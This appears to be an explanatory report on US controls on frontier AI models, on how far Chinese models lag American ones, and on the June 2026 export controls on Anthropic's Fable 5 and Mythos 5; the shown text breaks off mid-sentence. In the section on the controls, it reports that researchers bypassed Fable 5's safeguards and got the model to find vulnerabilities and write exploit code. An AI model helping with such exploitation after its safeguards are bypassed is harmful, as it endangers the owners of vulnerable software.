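# Does competition from foreign AI labs push governments to loosen restrictions on domestic frontier models?

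## What governments limit and what counts as loosening

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing them. Some frontier models can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which gives governments a reason to restrict who uses them. Whenever a foreign developer releases a near-frontier model (one a few months behind the best on some measure), critics of restriction have more reason to argue that it drives customers away from domestic companies and protects little, because an adversary can get much the same thing elsewhere.

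It is hard to tell from headlines whether foreign competition has persuaded governments to loosen restrictions. Officials can relax a limit without repealing it, and they cite competition with China so often that the mention alone is weak evidence of why they acted.

### Where a government can limit a model

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a law firm's summary, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's outputs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download and run it, and nobody can take it back. The developer of a closed-weight (or closed) model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API, which lets one company's software call another's. A closed developer can therefore cut a customer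 off, and most access limits depend on that ability.

The most direct limit is a ban on sending model weights abroad without permission. The United States adopted one in January 2025 in a regulation commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS would have presumed approval for eighteen foreign destinations, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and denial for the rest, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS believed no existing model met the threshold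 but expected some to reach it soon.

The rule covered only closed models, consistent with US export law, which generally does not restrict published technology. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have avoided the burden.

A government can also restrict foreign nationals' use of a model even when its weights don't move. The Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. Such a restriction can also affect domestic users. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, saying it could not block only foreign users at short notice.

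Governments can also act earlier, by reviewing models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, sets out the current American process, which is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The 30 days are counted back from that release, although press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

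The same order provides for the government to help choose the trusted partners, which gives it a say in which customers get a model first. In July 2026 two unnamed people told CNBC that officials were now dictating the choice, according to a CNBC story reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. OpenAI had already said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who was taking part. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank.

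They have a point about the effect, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for two weeks will take a request more seriously. But informal requests make loosenings harder to count. Officials publish a notice when they drop a rule, but when they drop a request, the only record may be a news story. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that as of 13 October 2026 the administration had not released even the framework for its voluntary reviews.

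Controls on AI chips limit what a foreign laboratory can build, whereas access limits restrict what a domestic laboratory can sell or release. Chip controls are still a useful comparison because officials hear a similar argument about them.

### Licences and deemed exports

Congress gave the President power over exports of sensitive civilian technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department exercises most of it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter looks up an item's classification to see whether it needs a licence for a given destination. If it does, the exporter applies, and BIS either refuses the licence or approves it, often with conditions. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that particular transactions now need a licence. Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter, as the law firm Mayer Brown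 explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq.

US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". Suppose a chip design company in Texas hires an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa. If the company would need a licence to send its design files to China, it also needs one before showing them to her or explaining the design to her in conversation.

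To apply for the licence, the employer describes the employee's job, the technology she will handle and the measures that will keep her from accessing anything else. It attaches a résumé covering her schooling, past jobs and any military service. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the bureau approves the licence if licensing policy allows the technology to go to her home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer agrees to the conditions. The employer should also state whether comparable technology is available abroad, though BIS accepts "N/A" as an answer. The standard licence lasts two years.

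How the rule applies depends on her legal status. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, it stops applying to her. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada after acquiring Chinese citizenship, BIS would as a general policy treat the release as an export to Canada, because it goes by her most recent status, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

An AI company's foreign engineer who can copy the weights looks much like the engineer in Texas, but a foreign customer who types a question and reads the answer does not, because the customer receives no technology or source code. BIS took that view of remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown therefore treats the June 2026 letter, which counted access as an export, as a new claim of power.

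### Four ways to loosen a limit

A government can loosen a limit by withdrawing it, narrowing it, weakening it in draft, or leaving it in law without enforcing it. These are best treated separately because they have different baselines and dates, and a foreign release could have caused the loosening only if it came first.

Withdrawing a rule ends a limit in law, but the date of withdrawal can be unclear, as it was for the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 Commerce issued two versions of a press release, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the regulation in February 2026 and pulled it back in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Formal rescission came in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets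 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, in a regulation whose main purpose was to tighten controls on chips. These dates span eighteen months, so someone who believes foreign competition drives loosening could probably find a foreign model release shortly before one of them.

Long before the rescission, on 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. Companies had been due to comply two days later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the announcement a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO found that the rule was still law, though Commerce acted as if it weren't, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.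 Either way, non-enforcement gives companies less security than repeal. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, presumably because officials who suspend enforcement can also resume it.

Narrowing a restriction keeps it in force but applies it to fewer cases. Two weeks after its order to Anthropic, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. A restriction can also narrow without a new government decision. WilmerHale explained that the AI Diffusion Rule excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest model with published weights. A large enough open-weight release from abroad would therefore have narrowed the American control.

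A weakened draft is harder to see because the stronger text may never become public. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The draft had a 90-day review period, which The Next Web describes as mandatory. The order he signed on 2 June had a voluntary 30-day review instead. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports the cut from 90 days to 30. The signed order was looser than the draft, but it still added a review that the law on 1 June did not have, so whether the administration "loosened" its policy that week depends on the baseline.

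### What "competition" can refer to

The actual release of a rival's model is the clearest case of foreign competition, because it has a date and outsiders can test the model to check any claim that it matches the best domestic ones.

Officials may also act on a release that they expect. The evidence is weaker here because plans slip, and the government's own policy can delay them. A government may cite an expected model as a reason to relax one limit while another of its limits holds that model back. *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian site Fraza, relays a November 2026 Reuters report that the Chinese company Z.ai had meant to launch its GLM-5.5 model by the end of the year. New American limits on computing power could push that into 2027. Moonshot expected a complete loss of foreign computing power to delay its Kimi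 K4 model to about the middle of 2027.

In its loosest sense, competition means general talk of a race. The June 2026 executive order opens with American leadership in AI and a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Commerce justified its treatment of the AI Diffusion Rule by the need to "maintain global AI dominance". Such language accompanies decisions both to relax and to restrict, even when no particular foreign model has prompted it. Because it is nearly constant, it cannot explain why a policy changed in one month and not in another. The talk itself may have grown out of many foreign releases over time, in which case competition would matter as a background condition. That is a weaker claim than saying a particular release changed a particular government's policy, and it requires different evidence.

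### Telling cause from coincidence

If foreign competition caused a loosening, the loosening should come after the rival's release, or at least after officials learned to expect it. This test rules out only a few explanations, because foreign releases are frequent. Moonshot alone has been releasing a major model about every six months, so a policy change will often come a few weeks after some foreign release, whatever its cause.

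The evidence that competition caused a loosening is stronger if officials gave competition as their reason, and stronger still if they named a model. But their statements can't be taken at face value, since beating China is a more attractive public reason than pleasing a company. Motives are also hard to infer when officials give no reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the June restrictions in his letter to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

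Governments may also loosen restrictions because of a lawsuit, a technical fix, a change of administration or lobbying. Lobbying is hard to separate from competition. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that Trump changed his mind in May 2026 after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and from technology executives. But AI companies were arguing that mandatory testing would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms. If that argument persuaded him, competition influenced him through lobbying, but if he wanted to oblige the callers, competition was the excuse. Only evidence of what was decisive in the conversation could distinguish the two, and such evidence is rare.

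Comparing cases is one way around this. If similar pressure in another country, or over another technology, led to no loosening or to tighter restrictions, then the pressure was not sufficient by itself, and something else contributed in the case where restrictions were loosened. Cases of tightening therefore need the same attention as cases of loosening.

The decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule shows how the tests work together. Any foreign model released in the four months between the rule and the press release would meet the timing test, but the approaching compliance date explains the timing just as well. Commerce did cite competition, though in general terms of dominance. There were also many other possible causes. A new administration had taken office and called its predecessor's policy "ill-conceived", and it objected to the regulatory burden and the strain on diplomatic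 relations, as the National Law Review reported. The chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the rule from its announcement, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The comparison test most weakens the case that competition caused the decision. In the same set of actions, Commerce issued guidance that using Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Because Commerce relaxed one control and tightened another at the same time, rivalry with China cannot by itself explain the direction of either decision.

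## How far foreign models trail and how the lag is measured

The claim that an access limit protects little depends on how soon an adversary could get an equivalent model elsewhere. Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of the variation in these estimates comes from different methods, so two analysts can give different figures for the same model without disagreeing about what it can do.

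### Calculating a lag

A rival model's capability lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when a leading developer first released a model that scored at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measures this lag with the Intelligence Index, a composite score that the company Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that China's Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 was released, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. When leading models improve quickly, a short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability.

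A rival's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3*. The research organisation Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. The gap averaged four months, up from three in Epoch's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

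The measured lag depends on what counts as a "significant" difference between models. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher.

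The measured lag also depends on which leading model a rival is compared with, because the rival's score often falls between those of two successive leading models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Comparing K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while comparing it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five.

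Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, whereas other analysts compare Chinese models with American ones. The results are usually similar because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. They would differ more if an American company released a strong open-weight model, which would shorten only the open-weight lag, or if Alibaba released a strong closed model, which would shorten only the Chinese lag.

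### The choice of benchmark

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated it in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked about as good as American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank.

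CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 200 extra points mean about three times the odds of success. CAISI estimated each model's ability from a table of results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus would succeed about 75% of the time on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

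Results on individual tests help explain why the estimates differ. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Both models were so close to the maximum score that these problems could barely distinguish them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks more easily than to private ones. Epoch found it plausible that developers of open models do more of this tuning, since their models tend to do worse on private tests.

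CAISI's results also call for some caution. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap while CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limits cherry-picking, but outsiders can't rerun its private tests. Private tests are still probably a better guide than public ones to how a model handles unfamiliar work, which is what most users and attackers would give it.

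Some widely reported figures measure the gap in benchmark scores rather than in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. CAISI, which estimated the lag in time, published its figure of eight months on 1 May. In the autumn, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and an Anthropic model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A two-point difference might represent a week of progress or half a year, depending on how quickly the leading models' scores had been rising.

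### Release dates and internal dates

Nearly all these estimates use public release dates because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model. Epoch warns that its figure may understate the gap, since the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American company tests a model for two months before release and a Chinese company releases its own at once, the public lag is two months shorter than the technical one. thezvi argues that when DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, it looked closer to the frontier than it was, partly because DeepSeek released it as soon as it could.

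The date that matters depends on the question. The public lag determines what customers can buy. The internal lag is a better guide to who will build the next model first, because developers use their own models in research. For an adversary who wants a copy that nobody can take away, the relevant date is when the weights are published. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, at most 11 days later, so choosing between those two dates makes little difference for that model.

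### The standing of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed public measurements of cyber capability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without seeing its source code, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

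AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

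In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months. The gap on cyber has since narrowed, but AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar on cyber to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's results suggest that public benchmarks overstated its ability. GLM-5.2 scored only about four percentage points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, but about eighteen points below it on the private PortBench.

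Assessments of Kimi K3 differed more. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours of its launch, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models at hacking. In "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

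The two institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models produced such attacks for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 produced none. The institutes did not express the lag in months. They called their results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on this benchmark alone.

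thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind in general ability, and probably six. He thought that its benchmark scores overstated its practical performance, partly because Moonshot reported them at maximum effort, which usually meant far more computation than rival models used in similar tests. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, said that in coding sessions it matched the best public models of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That also implies a lag of roughly four to six months, although Ball's employer competes with Moonshot.

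Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, were more impressed. They wrote that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic its money, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. This is compatible with the institutes' findings, because a model can be good enough for most paid programming and still fail at the hardest kinds of hacking. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence that access limits send customers to foreign companies than that adversaries can already get the same dangerous abilities abroad.

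### Cost per task

Analysts usually compare the best score that each model can reach, but users and attackers have limited budgets. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about seventy with DeepSeek. At equal spending, the lag would therefore be shorter, but only on tasks that the cheaper model sometimes completes.

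DeepSeek's price advantage depends on which American model it is compared with. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. But Opus was an expensive flagship. When CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven benchmarks.

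Kimi K3 had a smaller price advantage than earlier Chinese models. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had reduced its lag partly by building a much larger model, which raised the price for users.

### Whether the lag will grow to nine months

By autumn 2026, some estimates of the lag had grown. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September finding that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and an October finding that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Mozilla's September estimate was still four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

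A later Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the lag could reach nine months but gave no calculation. It also presented Epoch's cyber result as a general gap in "intelligence". The article reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This 18-point gap is twice the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two comparisons.

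There were still two reasons to expect a longer lag. American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and the US had a new rule on renting computing power abroad. A Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reported that the efforts against distillation had already slowed Chinese developers and that the rule threatened further delays. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

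In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected blocking distillation and limiting computing power to take effect at different speeds. Blocking distillation affects the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates that companies release between flagships. Limits on computing power affect the large initial training runs that flagships need. The effect would also vary by company, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than others do.

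Slower releases alone could produce an average lag of nine months. Suppose Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and each of its new models were three months behind on release day. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before each new model, and average six. With a release every twelve months, it would grow from three to fifteen, and average nine. The real lag could be shorter because other Chinese developers release models in between. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, while its next flagship was late. The lag could also be longer, since a developer with less computing power may be further behind on release day.

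### How capabilities spread to followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why followers can keep matching the leaders' earlier capabilities without overtaking them. Training a model to a given level costs less over time because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result.

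This has two consequences. More developers can afford any given capability, which the three call the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The leaders can therefore reach new capabilities while the followers reach the old ones.

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train and that efficiency doubles every year. A follower with $25 million can afford it after two years. By then a leader that still spends $100 million gets four times as much out of its budget as it used to, and has moved on. In general, if the leader spends R times as much as the follower and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the lag in years is

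log R / log g.

The lag stays constant as long as R and g do. It grows if the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, even though every existing capability is becoming cheaper. A follower that keeps matching last year's models hasn't necessarily reduced the lag.

The measured lag is much shorter than this formula would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Even if efficiency improved tenfold every year, a sixteenfold advantage would give a lag of more than 14 months. National totals are a poor proxy for the computing power one company uses on one model, which may explain some of the difference. Followers also learn from published research, rent chips abroad and distil the leaders' models. These shortcuts depend partly on American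 companies and policy, so the lag can change and doesn't reflect Chinese ability alone.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the developers that spend the most will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so testing their models gives governments early warning of what many others will soon have. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

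### How much of the lead a release delay uses up

The US executive order of June 2026 set a 90-day review in draft and a 30-day review in the signed version. The lag gives a rough way to compare these two periods. Suppose an American company finishes a model and a Chinese rival will release an equivalent 120 days later. If the American company releases its model immediately, it has the market to itself for 120 days. A 90-day delay cuts that public lead by three quarters, to 30 days, while a 30-day delay cuts it by a quarter, to 90 days.

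These shares depend heavily on which estimate of the lag one uses, as the following table shows. It counts a month as 30 days.

| Estimate | Lag | Share used by a 30-day delay | Share used by a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | 25% | 75% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months | 17% | 50% |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months | 14–17% | 43–50% |
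| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months | 13% | 38% |
| Tom's Hardware, possible future lag | 9 months | 11% | 33% |

The calculation probably overstates how much of the lead a delay would use up. The published lags are measured between public releases, so they already exclude any time American companies spent testing finished models. The lead would be longer if it were counted from the day the American model was ready, and the same delay would be a smaller share of it. The company also keeps working during the delay and can use the finished model to help build the next one. If the government delays every model by 90 days, each comes out 90 days late, but the delays don't accumulate.

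The example also assumes that the rival's release date is fixed. A Chinese developer that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the American model, so delaying the American release may delay the Chinese one too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point about slowing American development as a whole. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and that the answer depends partly on how much of China's progress derives from the United States.

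Delaying a model's public release doesn't have to shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If software companies and banks can use the model from the first day, they still have the full 120 days, even though the delay cuts the commercial lead to 30 days.

A foreign model's lag in general ability may differ from its lag in the ability that worries the government. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability when it appeared, according to Epoch AI, so a rival four months behind in general ability could have been much further behind in hacking. CAISI, however, found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber capability than overall.

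A model can also be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch had placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In October 2026 it reported that the model had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

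## The US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. It withdrew the controls 18 days later. In between, GLM-5.2 came out, a Chinese open-weight model that trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months. The controls probably ended mainly because Anthropic gave the government what it had asked for. GLM-5.2 appeared too late to have started that process, though it may have sped up the end of it.

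### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models in cyber defence. The administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, according to *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

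Officials changed their minds after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Fortune (2026) traces the order to that call. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Both accounts may be true, since the call could have prompted the evaluation.

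Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but no narrower response was practical that evening.

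News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy or obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because the regulation he cited applies only where such a risk exists, so he had to assert one, but he did not explain how the models created it. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

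The legal basis was also shaky. The military-intelligence regulation applies to specific countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Lutnick also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used. And the order depended on treating access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument Commerce could make, that giving access amounts to handing over the technology because foreign developers can distil a model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work back from them to the source code.

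Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) set out the company's objections on the day of the order. Anthropic complied, but called the episode a misunderstanding. It had seen a demonstration in which the bypass was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

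### From the first talks to the return of Fable 5

Negotiations began almost at once. On Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. In an interview that aired on 19 June, President Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a security threat, though he might have done "a week ago", according to California Insider. A meeting with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at that week's G7 summit in France had influenced him.

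Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he was satisfied with the safeguards for certain trusted partners. The partners, listed in an annex, were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). They and their foreign employees could now use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

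On the same day, after showing the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do, OpenAI announced the limited release that officials had requested. Mayer Brown noted that OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. OpenAI also said the reviews were not sustainable. It had launched the models publicly by 9 July, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as back in the race after a "voluntary" delay, putting that word in quotation marks.

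On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. His letter recorded the company's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He also wrote that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter", and that it could require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

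Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gives the company's more detailed version of what it promised:

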